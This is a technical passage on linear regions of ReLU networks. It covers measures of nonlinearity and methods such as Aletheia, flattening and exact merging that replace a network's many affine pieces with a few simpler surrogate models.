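Two neighbouring activation regions normally differ in a single unit, which is on in one region and off in the other. In the product formula for the slope matrix, one diagonal entry of one $D^{(l)}$ changes from 0 to 1. The slope matrices $A$ and $A'$ of the two regions therefore differ by

$$A' - A = u\,v^{\top},$$

where $v$ is the gradient of the unit's input with respect to $x$, and $u$ is the change in the network's outputs when the unit's output rises by one. For the second unit of the example $f$, $v=1$ and $u=-0.5$, so the slope falls by 0.5 at $x=1$. The two affine maps agree on the boundary because the network is continuous, and at a distance $t$ from it they differ by $\|u\|\,\|v\|\,t$. A surrogate can ignore the boundary if the unit barely affects the output or if its input barely changes with $x$.

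Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that nearby regions, which they call polytopes, should compute similar functions. They assume that no unit has unusually large weights, and they did not measure the affine maps. The sawtooth $T^{10}$ violates this assumption, since its neighbouring pieces have slopes of 1,024 and −1,024.

Small changes between neighbouring regions can also add up. In the network that approximates $x^2$ with 1,024 pieces, each slope differs from the next by only about 0.002, but the first slope is almost 0 and the last is almost 2. A surrogate can merge a few similar neighbours at a time, but how many it can merge depends on whether the changes accumulate or cancel.

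Regions that are far apart can also have similar affine maps. When they do, a surrogate needs fewer distinct formulas, but not necessarily fewer connected pieces.

### Bends along a line

Earlier methods counted the regions along a line by checking the activation pattern at evenly spaced points, which can miss regions narrower than the spacing. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) instead move along the line from one region boundary to the next.

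They start at an input $x_0$ and move in a direction $d$. Inside the current region, the input to every unit in every layer changes at a constant rate along the line. If unit $j$ has input $z_j$ at the starting point and rate $s_j$, its input after a step $\lambda$ is $z_j + \lambda s_j$, which reaches zero at

$$\lambda_j = -\frac{z_j}{s_j}.$$

The smallest positive $\lambda_j$ over all units gives the next boundary. The algorithm steps across it, recomputes the inputs and rates for the new activation pattern, and repeats. Each step takes one pass through the network.

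At $x_0 = 0.5$ in the example $f$, the three units have inputs 0.5, −0.5 and −0.7, all of which rise at rate 1 as $x$ moves to the right. The first input is already positive, so it doesn't reach zero in this direction. The second reaches zero after a step of 0.5 and the third after 0.7, so the next boundary is at $x=1$. The algorithm always moves by at least one millionth to avoid getting stuck on a boundary, so it can miss regions shorter than that. Only 2% of the regions it found were that short.

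The same paper measures how far the network departs from a straight line between two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1 = x_0 + d$. For each output, let $a$ be the affine function along the line that matches the network at both ends. The absolute deviation is the area between the two:

$$\|d\|\int_0^1 \big|N(x_0+td) - a(t)\big|\,dt, \qquad a(t) = N(x_0) + t\,\big(N(x_1)-N(x_0)\big).$$

On $[0,3]$, the three-region $f$ has an absolute deviation of 1.04 and the two-region $g$ has 1.045. Adding the cancelling pair of units to $f$ gives it a fourth region but leaves the deviation unchanged. Dividing the deviation by the length of the interval gives the average absolute error when the surrogate is the straight line through the function's values at the two endpoints.

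Gamba and colleagues applied both measures to image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The classifiers were VGG8, an eight-layer network of the VGG type, and ResNet18, an 18-layer network with skip connections, with a base width of 16 (a quarter of the standard width). The lines formed 1,024 closed paths, each starting at a training image and joining eight copies of it shifted along a circle with a radius of four pixels.

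They then changed the training in ways that should make the learned function more or less nonlinear. For example, noisy labels force a network to memorise, while data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) makes the function smoother. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 paths on which each measure was higher in the setting expected to produce the more nonlinear function, averaged over three training runs.

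| More nonlinear setting, and what it is compared with | VGG8, deviation | VGG8, regions | ResNet18, deviation | ResNet18, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noisy labels, clean labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 100% noisy labels, clean labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| No augmentation, augmentation | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |
| After training, before training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

The deviation rose almost every time. The number of regions did not rise consistently, and for VGG8 it fell on nearly every path when the labels were noisy. Across all settings, the rank correlation between the two measures on the same paths ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, so the number of regions a path crosses is a poor predictor of how much the function bends there. The deviation did not rank the networks perfectly either, since it failed to separate VGG8 networks with 40% noisy labels from those with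 60%.

A more recent paper, *Expressivity Saturation*, counts regions exactly along one-dimensional paths in fully connected networks of 160 to 384 hidden neurons. Its subtitle describes "reduced affine region usage under increasing task complexity", the same direction as the VGG8 result.

In the experiment most relevant to surrogates, Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks with base widths up to the standard 64 on CIFAR-10, with 20% noisy labels and no augmentation. As the width increased, the test error fell, rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. It peaked at a width of 16, where the network first fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The absolute deviation peaked at the same width, but the number of regions along the paths rose throughout.

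Beyond a width of 16, the networks had more boundaries but stayed closer to a straight line along the path. Gamba and colleagues describe this change as increased local similarity of the regions. Either the individual bends became smaller or they cancelled each other more. In both cases, a surrogate can approximate the function along the path with fewer pieces.

However, the deviation depends on the scale of the outputs. Doubling every output doubles the deviation without moving any boundary or changing any predicted class. Part of the fall in deviation in wide networks could therefore come from smaller differences between scores rather than straighter functions. Dividing the deviation by the standard deviation of the outputs would remove the effect of scale.

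The paths also stay very close to training images, where the network may be unusually regular. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) reported in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* that boundaries tend to move away from training points during training. Their evidence was upper bounds for small networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in 6×6-pixel images. Low deviation on a path of slightly shifted copies doesn't show whether two different photographs have similar affine maps.

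### Grouping the affine maps of MNIST networks

An earlier experiment compared regions across a whole dataset. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues trained four networks on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The smallest had one hidden layer of 128 units. The second had two convolutional layers, with 10 and 20 filters, and a layer of 50 units. The other two were Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, both standard large architectures.

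Even in the simple networks, fewer than 1% of the images shared a region with another image. The question was whether the affine maps in these regions were still similar enough to replace with a few typical ones.

Sattelberg and colleagues computed the network's affine map at each training image. An MNIST network has ten outputs, one per digit, and each output has its own list of coefficients, one per pixel, plus a constant. They treated each list as a point in a high-dimensional space and clustered the points for each output separately using k-means, which divides points into $k$ clusters and represents each cluster by its average.

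To classify a test image, they computed its affine map from the original network and found the nearest cluster average for each output. They applied those ten averages to the image and chose the digit with the highest result. The table shows the number of correct answers on the 10,000 test images.

| Clusters per output | One hidden layer | Convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
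| Original network | 9,603 | 9,807 | 9,908 | 9,892 |
| 1 | 8,679 | 6,766 | 974 | 1,432 |
| 10 | 9,231 | 8,639 | 9,660 | 8,166 |
| 100 | 9,434 | 9,382 | 9,689 | 8,458 |
| 1,000 | 9,508 | 9,586 | 9,695 | 8,982 |
| 10,000 | 9,554 | 9,696 | 9,752 | 9,381 |

With one cluster, every image gets the same affine map, so this row gives the results for a surrogate with only one piece. This surrogate works fairly well for the network with one hidden layer. For Inception-v3 it is no better than guessing, since a random choice among ten digits would be right about 1,000 times.

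With ten clusters, Inception-v3 gets 9,660 answers right, more than the original network with one hidden layer does. ResNet-152 loses 1,726 correct answers with ten clusters and still loses 511 with 10,000, even though the average cluster then contains only six training images. Two large networks with nearly the same test accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well their affine maps group together.

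These results do not provide a standalone surrogate with ten regions. Such a surrogate would have to choose the affine map from the image alone, but choosing a cluster for a new image requires the image's own affine map, and computing that map requires running the original network. Sattelberg and colleagues say that they have no way to turn the clusters into a simpler network and that the method is purely a tool for analysis.

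Using the original network to choose a cluster for each image may also make the clusters look better than they are. Suppose each output had just two clusters, the constant 0 and the constant 1, and the output for the digit predicted by the original network received the 1. These clusters would reproduce every prediction of the network, even though neither constant depends on the image. K-means doesn't construct clusters this way, but the affine map at an image may contain a lot of information about the digit, and the choice of cluster can carry that information into the approximation.

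The combined function can also have far more regions than there are clusters. The cluster is selected independently for each output, so ten clusters for each of ten outputs allow up to ten billion combinations. The images that share a combination may lie in many separate parts of the input space, and the function can jump at the boundaries between regions.

K-means may miss some similarities between maps because it compares their coefficients instead of their outputs. Two maps with very different coefficients can give the same outputs on real images if the coefficients differ only for pixels that are always black. This might explain some of ResNet-152's losses, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

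The table measures task accuracy, not fidelity to the original network. When the number of correct answers falls from 9,908 to 9,660, at least 248 answers must have changed. More may have changed, because wrong answers can become right or turn into different wrong ones. Sattelberg and colleagues also caution that MNIST is a simple, nearly linear dataset, which may skew the results. A network trained on it is less likely to need very different affine maps than one trained on photographs.

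A second experiment fitted a linear transformation from the affine maps of one network to those of another. Maps from ResNet-152, transformed to fit those of Inception-v3, classified 9,838 test images correctly, close to Inception-v3's own 9,908. Maps from Inception-v3, transformed to fit those of the network with one hidden layer, classified only 8,868 correctly. The affine maps of different architectures are therefore related, though this method also needs the original network for every new image.

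### Listing every region

Sampling regions at training images misses every region that contains none of them. For small networks, newer tools can list every region in a domain, along with its boundaries and affine map. SplineCam, from 2023, did this for two-dimensional slices of the input space, and tools from 2025 and 2026 do it for the full input space.

Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, build a tree of activation patterns by setting units to on or off, layer by layer from the first. Each choice adds linear inequalities. The search can abandon a branch once no input satisfies all the inequalities on it, which avoids checking every pattern.

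The tool in *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also works layer by layer. For each region found so far, it uses linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, to find which units of the next layer switch inside it. The boundaries where these units switch divide the region into parts. The tool starts from the part that contains a known point and crosses one boundary at a time until it has visited every part. This search is complete because boundary crossings connect all the parts of a convex region. The tool repeats the process for each layer and returns every final region with a point from its interior.

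Wei and colleagues define a region as an affine piece, but their algorithm separates regions by activation pattern, so it counts activation regions instead. Both definitions are among the six that Stargalla and colleagues compare.

Listing every region quickly becomes impractical as a network grows. Wei and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units and counted the regions in a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1. They found 742 regions with two inputs, 15,800 with three, 188,312 with four and 2,149,855 with five. A network with four inputs and four layers of 32 units had 2,294,901 regions. The worst-case running time contains the factor $n^{dL+1}$ for a network with $d$ inputs and $L$ layers of $n$ units each. For an MNIST network with three layers, the exponent would be 2,353.

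In both papers, skip connections increase the number of regions. Joyce and Verschelde compared untrained networks with six layers of five neurons, which averaged 207 regions with skip connections and 118 without. Wei and colleagues trained networks of width 32 on a two-dimensional classification problem. After training, the network with four skip connections had 21,263 regions, three times as many as the same network without them. Given Gamba and colleagues' results, these counts alone don't show that networks with skip connections are harder to approximate.

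Neither paper compares the affine maps themselves, although a complete list would make this easy for a small network. Joyce and Verschelde do measure how often a test image falls in the same region as some training image. When it does, a stored copy of that region's affine map gives the network's exact output. The table shows the average share of such test images for 50 networks without skip connections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the CIFAR-10 images were in greyscale.

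| Hidden layers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | 99.7% | 91% | 96% |
| 3 layers of 16 neurons | 93% | 24% | 48% |
| 3 layers of 32 neurons | 32% | 0.07% | 0.7% |

Exact sharing of affine maps nearly disappears by the time a network has 96 hidden neurons, except on MNIST. A list of affine maps can therefore replace a tiny network exactly on most inputs, but a small surrogate for a larger network has to treat regions with slightly different maps as one. The networks with the most sharing were also the least accurate. On MNIST, average accuracy was 79% for the smallest network and 94% for the largest.

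### Regions in language models

Language models contain softmax attention and normalisation layers, which are not piecewise affine, and most use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. Studies of these models therefore use looser notions of a region, and most look at a model's internal activations instead of its original input.

Black and colleagues proposed the polytope lens, which interprets networks through groups of neighbouring regions. In GPT-2 small, they recorded only whether each neuron's input was above or below zero and clustered the resulting on/off codes. Some clusters in early layers grouped related fragments of text, such as "http" and "https", and clusters in later layers tended to group terms with related meanings, such as different words for patients in medical trials. Similar inputs thus have similar codes, which fits the idea that neighbouring regions do similar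 things but doesn't show how similar their functions are.

They also measured the density of boundaries in InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each pair of images, they counted the units that were on for one image and off for the other, then divided that count by the distance between the images' internal activations. Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the gap grew in later layers. In an untrained network, the density was not lower within classes. The number of boundaries is a poor guide to how much a function bends, so this result is better evidence of where a network places its boundaries than of how many a surrogate could remove.

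Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured the outputs directly. They recorded a model's activations after the first layer at the last word of each of two prompts, then moved from one set to the other in 50 steps along a straight line. At each step, they ran the rest of the model and measured how far its final activations were from those of the first prompt. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

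Along the line between two dissimilar prompts, the final activations changed little at first, then jumped, then levelled off. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as two large stable regions with a sharp boundary between them. In Qwen2-0.5B, which has 4,864 gates (the units that switch) in each layer, hundreds or thousands of last-layer gates changed sign between the two ends of the line. Most of these gates' boundaries evidently had little effect on the output. Comparing only the two ends in one layer underestimates the number of boundaries crossed, so the contrast between the many gate boundaries and the one sharp boundary is probably even greater.

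Along such a line, a surrogate with three pieces might be enough, with a steep piece between two nearly flat ones. The measurement can't confirm this because it reduces thousands of activations to a single distance, which can stay constant while the activations change. For similar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the distance grew almost in proportion to the step along the line. An affine map would produce proportional growth, but so could other functions.

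The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, while randomly initialised models had almost straight curves. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. They describe their evidence on the size of stable regions as indirect.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, has since rewritten the computation of much larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, as a linear map for one input sequence at a time. At standard 32-bit precision, the map reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one millionth. Despite the title, the map is valid only at the input for which Golden computes it, not in a neighbourhood around it.

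The Swish activation function shows why. It multiplies its input $x$ by $\sigma(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends smoothly on $x$. At $x=1$, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.731. Golden's method freezes this factor at that value, which gives the linear function $0.731x$. This function matches Swish exactly at $x=1$, but at $x=1.1$ it gives 0.804, whereas Swish gives 0.825. The ordinary tangent at $x=1$ gives 0.824, so it approximates Swish much better near $x=1$. The method also freezes the input-dependent factors in normalisation and attention.

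For any function and any non-zero input, some matrix maps that input to the correct output. The existence of such a matrix for every input to a language model is therefore not evidence that the model has few regions, or that two inputs could share a matrix. Golden computes a new matrix for every sequence and uses the matrix's structure to interpret the prediction.

A surrogate could also simplify one layer at a time. Each layer of GPT-2 contains attention and a small two-layer network, the MLP. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) tests the usual assumption that a language model would fail without the MLP's activation function, and concludes that half of the nonlinearity is unnecessary. Removing the activation function reduces the MLP to an affine map, which has $d^2+d$ parameters for activations of dimension $d$, compared with $8d^2+5d$ for the MLP.

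*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) gives the most explicit account so far of regions in a language model. Ma and Wolfinger apply it to models such as Phi-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They start with a model that receives only one token (a word or part of a word). The token can attend only to itself, so the attention weight is always 1 and the attention block becomes linear. The theorem leaves out the normalisation layers. Without them, the whole computation is piecewise affine if the activation functions are. With more tokens, Ma and Wolfinger treat the influence of the other tokens as a shift that moves the activations from one region to another.

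One method handles smooth activation functions by replacing each one with a small ReLU network that is accurate to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ on a given dataset. General approximation theorems guarantee that such replacements exist, but not that they have few regions.

Ma and Wolfinger then label each region with the token that the model would predict from it if the other tokens had no further influence. Grouping regions by label leaves at most one group per token in the vocabulary. But two regions with the same label can have very different affine maps, because the label records only which token has the highest score. A single region can also contain activations that lead to different tokens, since the scores vary inside it. A surrogate that kept only the labels could reproduce the model's top prediction, but not its probabilities.

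## Merging regions and refitting an affine model to each

The most direct way to simplify a trained network is to list its regions, group those with similar affine maps, and give each group one affine model. Sattelberg and colleagues only grouped the regions in their MNIST experiment, so they still needed the original network's affine map for every new image. Aletheia, a toolkit Sudjianto and colleagues introduced in 2020, also fits a new model to each group. On small tabular datasets, it replaced dozens to thousands of regions with about ten or fewer, sometimes with no loss of task accuracy. However, Sudjianto and colleagues did not measure how closely the merged models match the original networks.

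### The Aletheia algorithm

Aletheia lists only the regions that contain training data. It runs every training example through the network and computes the affine map for each activation pattern that occurs.

One network with four hidden layers of 40 units, trained on the FicoHeloc credit records, had 7,423 regions for about 7,900 training examples. Sudjianto and colleagues counted the regions that held a single example or, in classification, examples of a single class. These made up 98.2% of the regions for FicoHeloc, 84.9% for CoCircles (points in two concentric rings) and 52.9% for BostonHouse (house prices). The data in such a region aren't enough to check the slope of its affine map, so they consider these maps unreliable and usually redundant.

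The merging algorithm has five steps, and a sixth is optional.

1. Find the centre of each region, which is the average of the training inputs in it.
2. Link each region to the $T$ regions with the nearest centres. $T$ starts at about 1% of the number of regions and increases until the links connect all of them.
3. Start with each region as its own cluster. Repeatedly merge linked clusters with similar affine maps until $K$ clusters remain. The distance between two maps is the Euclidean distance between their lists of coefficients, including the constant.
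4. Absorb every cluster with too few training examples (fewer than about 30, say) into the nearest large cluster.
5. Fit a new affine model to the training examples in each cluster, with a penalty on large coefficients if there are many inputs.
6. If a network is preferable to a list of models, "flatten" the models into a network with one hidden layer.

The method chooses $K$ by searching over values from 1 to 20. *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2021) applies the same clustering and absorption steps to networks that classify text.

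The example $f$ has three affine maps, with slopes 1, 0.5 and 0 and constants 0, 0.5 and 1.1. The first two maps are a distance of 0.71 apart, and the last two are 0.78 apart. With $K=2$, the clustering algorithm therefore merges the first two regions and keeps the break at $x=1.2$.

The choice of regions to merge depends on where zero lies on the input scale. If the slope changes by $s$ at a breakpoint $b$, the constants on the two sides differ by $sb$, so the distance between the maps is $|s|\sqrt{1+b^2}$. A bend far from zero is therefore treated as larger than an identical bend close to zero. Subtracting 3 from every input moves the breaks to $-2$ and $-1.8$. The function keeps its shape, but the algorithm merges the last two regions instead. Comparing the two maps' outputs on the data in both regions would avoid this.

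### Accuracy after merging

Sudjianto and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times on four datasets. The networks had four hidden layers of 40 units, except for BostonHouse, where they had two layers of 20. The table shows average AUC on test data for the classification tasks and average mean squared error, where lower is better, for the others. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

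| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Merged | Flattened | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChirpWave | error | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 | 10.28 |
| CoCircles | AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 9.38 |
| BostonHouse | error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 3.95 |
| FicoHeloc | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 1.55 |

The loss in accuracy depends on how nonlinear the task is. ChirpWave is a noisy wave of one variable with a little over eight half-waves, so ten pieces allow barely more than one per half-wave, and the error rises by about half. CoCircles needs a circular boundary between its classes, which a few straight pieces can only approximate. The increase in error for BostonHouse is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.0027 for the original networks. FicoHeloc often needs only one affine model, and Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that a deep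 network is unnecessary for it.

The networks' affine maps also differ between the tasks before refitting. For CoCircles, the map from the region with the most training examples has an AUC of 0.498 on the whole training set, which is about chance, so it does not carry over to other regions. For FicoHeloc, the maps from several of the largest regions do better on the whole training set than on their own regions' examples. These maps have similar coefficients, which is some evidence that the network is close to affine on this data.

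### Refitting to the true labels

The table measures task accuracy, not fidelity to the network. Step 5 fits the models to the true labels, and the scores compare their predictions with the true test labels, so neither step penalises a merged model for disagreeing with the network.

The scores don't always reveal much about the network. On FicoHeloc, only one cluster remains, so step 5 fits a single logistic regression to all the training labels. An untrained network would give the same AUC if the algorithm merged all its regions. The score of 0.805 shows that a linear model is enough for the task, but it is not evidence that the network itself is close to linear.

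Step 5 could easily fit each affine model to the network's scores instead of the labels, and the test could compare the affine models' scores with the network's on new inputs. Refitting to the labels can correct the network's mistakes, but each correction lowers fidelity to the network.

Aletheia also computes p-values and confidence intervals for the coefficients of the merged models. These describe how the inputs relate to the labels, so a significant coefficient doesn't show that the network relies on that input. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the clusters as fixed in advance even though the same training data helped determine them.

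### The home-lending case

Sudjianto and colleagues also applied Aletheia to a network trained on Wells Fargo mortgage data to predict which borrowers would default. The network had 55 inputs and two hidden layers of five ReLUs each. The training data, balanced so that about half the loans were defaults, fell into 62 regions, 14 of which held only one loan or one class of loan. Merging reduced the 62 regions to three.

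| Merged region | Training loans | Share that defaulted | AUC within the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 5,602 | 46% | 0.831 |
| Low credit quality | 747 | 90% | 0.680 |
| High credit quality | 219 | 15% | 0.987 |

The test AUC rose slightly, from 0.8316 to 0.8388. But elsewhere the same paper gives the original network's test AUC as 0.8429, which would mean that merging lowered it slightly.

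The three models are easy to compare. In the largest region, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value matter most. For borrowers of low credit quality, the most important input is whether they are already behind on payments. For those of high credit quality, it matters whether the loan predates the 2007 financial crisis. A bank can check these patterns against its staff's knowledge of lending, which would be much harder with 62 sets of coefficients. The third model is less trustworthy than its AUC suggests, because it has 55 inputs and was fitted to data with only about 32 defaults.

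Most of the 62 regions seem redundant for ranking borrowers. The affine map from the network's largest region, applied to all the training loans without refitting, has an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.848 for the whole network.

### Jumps at the boundaries

A ReLU network is continuous, but fitting a separate model to each merged region usually gives a surrogate with jumps.

In the example, merging the first two regions of $f$ leaves the intervals $[0,1.2]$ and $[1.2,3]$. Fitting an affine model to $f$ itself on each interval by least squares, with inputs spread evenly, gives about $0.963x+0.014$ on the first and 1.1 on the second. The surrogate drops from 1.169 to 1.1 at $x=1.2$, although $f$ never decreases. Its worst-case error is 0.069, compared with 0.05 for the continuous surrogate $g$, which has the same number of pieces.

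In a lending model, a jump means that two almost identical applicants can receive clearly different scores. A jump can also reverse the effect of an input. Here, a small increase in $x$ across the jump lowers the output even though neither affine model has a negative slope, so readers can't see the reversal from the coefficients alone.

Jumps provide a simple test of fidelity. If the surrogate jumps by $J$ at some point, its worst-case error is at least $J/2$, because the network has only one value there and cannot be close to both sides. We can compute this lower bound from the surrogate alone. In the example it is 0.035, about half the true worst-case error. A low bound does not show that the surrogate is accurate, since even a surrogate without jumps can be far from the network.

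### Merged regions that are not convex

Activation regions are convex, but merged regions may not be. If we divide a square into four smaller squares and merge three of them, the result is L-shaped. Describing it with linear inequalities requires an "or", such as "left half or bottom half".

Aletheia may merge regions that don't touch, because it links regions by the distances between their centres, not by shared boundaries. A plot can show the merged regions when there are two inputs, but with 55 inputs a merged region can usually be described only by listing the activation regions it came from.

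This matters for verification and optimisation, where the usual methods handle one convex region at a time. The home-lending surrogate has three affine models, but describing where each one applies may take as many as 62 convex regions. Merging shortens the list of formulas but doesn't necessarily make these computations easier.

### Assigning a new input to a region

To use the merged model on a new input, Aletheia runs the original network and records the activation pattern. It then looks up the pattern's merged region in a table and applies that region's affine model to the input. The merged model therefore still needs the whole network, even though its final formula is simple.

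A new input can also have a pattern that never occurred in training. Aletheia then treats the input as the centre of a new region and finds the nearest known regions. This is probably common for the FicoHeloc network, where nearly every training example had its own pattern. Two inputs with the same unseen pattern may be closest to different known regions and receive different affine models, in which case the borders of the merged regions no longer follow the network's own boundaries.

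### Flattening into one hidden layer

The optional sixth step produces a small network that works without the original. The network has one hidden ReLU per cluster, and each ReLU takes the output of that cluster's merged affine model as its input. A regression on the labels sets the output weights, and further training adjusts the whole network. The home-lending version has three hidden units and a test AUC of 0.8368, almost as high as the merged model's.

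The flattened network has no jumps and its activation regions are convex, but it is not equivalent to the merged model. The merged model applies one affine formula to each input, whereas the flattened network sums the contributions of all active units. In the example, both merged formulas are positive everywhere on $[0,3]$, so both hidden units are always active and the flattened network is a single straight line, which only the further training can bend again.

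Flattening is better suited to classification. A hidden unit switches where its affine formula equals zero, and for a classifier that is where the formula changes its prediction from one class to the other, so the bends start near useful places. On all four datasets, flattened networks did better than networks of the same size that started from random weights. On CoCircles, the flattened network had an AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.828 for the randomly initialized one.

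Flattening first appeared in *The Self-Simplifying Machine* (Knauth, 2020), a companion paper by one of Aletheia's developers. This version does not merge regions. It turns every non-constant affine map into a hidden unit and fits only the output weights, by logistic regression. That is a convex problem, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Knauth tested it on networks trained to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with 25 networks of each of 12 sizes. Flattening raised average accuracy from 97.5% to 97.8% for networks with five layers of 20 units, but lowered it from 89.8% to 88.2% for networks with one layer of five units.

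Flattening the network makes it larger at first. A home-lending network with three hidden layers of ten units had 202 activation patterns on the data, and its flattened version had 201 hidden units. The boundaries of those 201 units could divide the 55-dimensional input space into far more regions than the original network had.

Knauth then reduces the number of regions by pruning, repeatedly removing the hidden unit with the smallest output weight and refitting the output layer. Removing a unit also removes its boundary, so the regions on either side merge in pairs. A unit with a small output weight bends the function only slightly, so removing it should change the function little. Removing many units at once is riskier because small bends can add up. The table shows the results on test data.

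| Home-lending network | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original, three layers of 10 units | 75.3% | 0.847 |
| Flattened, 201 units | 76.6% | 0.846 |
| Pruned to 17 units | 76.8% | 0.846 |
| Pruned to 3 units | 76.0% | 0.843 |
| Pruned to 2 units | 75.9% | 0.843 |

The network with two hidden units has two regions that contain data, and its AUC is only 0.004 lower. Knauth chose the 17-unit network because it had the highest test accuracy, so its score is slightly inflated. The output weights again come from the true labels, and the table again does not measure fidelity.

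Even with two regions, the coefficients can be misleading. In the smaller region, a higher credit score increases the predicted risk of default. Knauth found that this region contains only safe loans, and the model classifies them all as safe because of a large negative constant. The slope has no effect on these decisions, but someone reading the coefficients might think the model penalises good credit.

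Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) object even to explanations based on the network's exact affine maps in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*. A region's map adds up contributions from many paths through the network, and some of these may favour opposite classes. In their small example, one path raises the output as an input $x_2$ increases and another lowers it by the same amount, so $x_2$ disappears from the map. The map correctly shows that the output doesn't depend on $x_2$ in that region, but it hides how the network arrived at that output. Averaging many regions into one model can hide more of the network's computation.

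### Merging without error

Merging is exact if it joins only regions with the same affine map. Control engineers need this because they often describe a machine or its controller by a list of regions, each with its own affine map, and a longer list takes more storage and computing time. *Optimal Complexity Reduction of Piecewise Affine Models based on Hyperplane Arrangements* (Geyer, Torrisi and Morari) gives an algorithm that finds the fewest regions possible when each new region must be a convex union of old ones with the same map and the new regions must not overlap.

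The algorithm labels each region with a plus or minus for every hyperplane, depending on which side of the hyperplane the region lies. For a network with one hidden layer, this label is the activation pattern. Geyer and colleagues prove that the union of two regions is convex exactly when their labels differ in one place. The algorithm can therefore test convexity by comparing labels, without solving linear programs.

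To merge the regions that share a formula, the algorithm starts with the smallest convex area that contains them and is bounded by the hyperplanes. If that area also contains regions with other formulas, the algorithm cuts it along one of the hyperplanes and continues with each part. It tries the different hyperplanes and abandons any sequence of cuts that can't beat the best result so far.

In a deep network, the boundaries of later layers bend where earlier units switch, so a single set of hyperplanes no longer describes all the regions. Geyer and colleagues encounter the same problem in systems where one threshold depends on another. The algorithm can still merge regions within each part that has its own hyperplanes, but it may miss merges across parts.

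In *Optimal complexity reduction of polyhedral piecewise affine systems* (2008), Torrisi, Morari and Geyer connect merging regions to Boolean minimisation, which looks for the shortest logical formula equivalent to a given one. Allowing the merged regions to overlap can reduce their number further. For example, two overlapping bars can cover a plus sign, but it takes three rectangles if they can't overlap. The overlap is harmless because the same affine function applies on both bars.

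Exact merging usually achieves little for trained networks, because two regions rarely have exactly the same affine map. Control engineers also have approximate methods, such as that of Christophersen, Zeilinger and colleagues (2007), which simplifies a controller while guaranteeing that the system remains stable and that its performance worsens by no more than a known amount; Aletheia has no comparable guarantee.

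### Exact lists and trees

An exact list of regions would make it possible to check a merged model everywhere. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, translate a network into pairs of an affine formula and the convex region where it applies. Their algorithm searches the activation patterns layer by layer, much as Joyce and Verschelde's does. Unlike Aletheia, it also finds regions that contain no training data.

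Preto and Finger tested their method on 1,100 small networks with random weights. The largest count was 1,852 regions, for a network with ten inputs and five layers of ten neurons. Networks with the same number of neurons arranged in ten layers of five had at most 228 regions, but they had only five inputs, which also limits the number of regions. Preto and Finger expect the lists of regions to become too long for networks of practical size, and they leave approximate versions to future work.

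In all but one of the 1,100 cases, the regions met a condition that allows a fast translation into maximums and minimums of the affine functions, and then into logic. A merged surrogate with jumps cannot be written this way, because maximums and minimums of affine functions are always continuous.

In the Dortmund thesis *Towards Formal Explainability*, Schlüter (2025) compiles networks into decision trees instead. Each branching point tests a linear inequality, and each leaf contains an affine map. The tree's size is at most proportional to the number of the network's regions, provided the compiler removes branches that no input can reach. In tests with 3,000 networks of two to four layers and 5 to 20 neurons per layer, every architecture produced unreachable branches, and they were more common in later layers.

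The compiler can also merge two neighbouring leaves if they are identical. Leaves that contain affine maps almost never are, but leaves that contain only the predicted class match more often because there are few classes. The smaller tree then gives exactly the same classifications as the network, but not its scores. Even so, Schlüter found that merging rarely reached beyond the last few levels of the tree, and suggests in the thesis that larger networks may require simplifications that change the function.

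Aletheia's merging is a simplification of this kind, and the trees could be used to measure the error it introduces. Replacing the affine map in each leaf of the network's tree with the model of its merged region would give a tree for the surrogate. Schlüter's method supports subtracting one tree from the other, which would give the error as an affine function on each region. A linear program per region would then find the worst-case error over a bounded domain. Regions without training data would first need their own merged region or a rule that assigns them to one. This calculation looks feasible for the home-lending network, which has only ten hidden units.

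### Clustering activation patterns

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026), the closest recent successor to Aletheia, groups activation patterns instead of affine maps. It first trains a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original deep network. It then clusters the on/off patterns of the hidden units into $K$ groups, called regimes, and fits a sparse linear model to each. The wide network usually has far fewer regions than the deep one, and its shorter patterns are easier to cluster.

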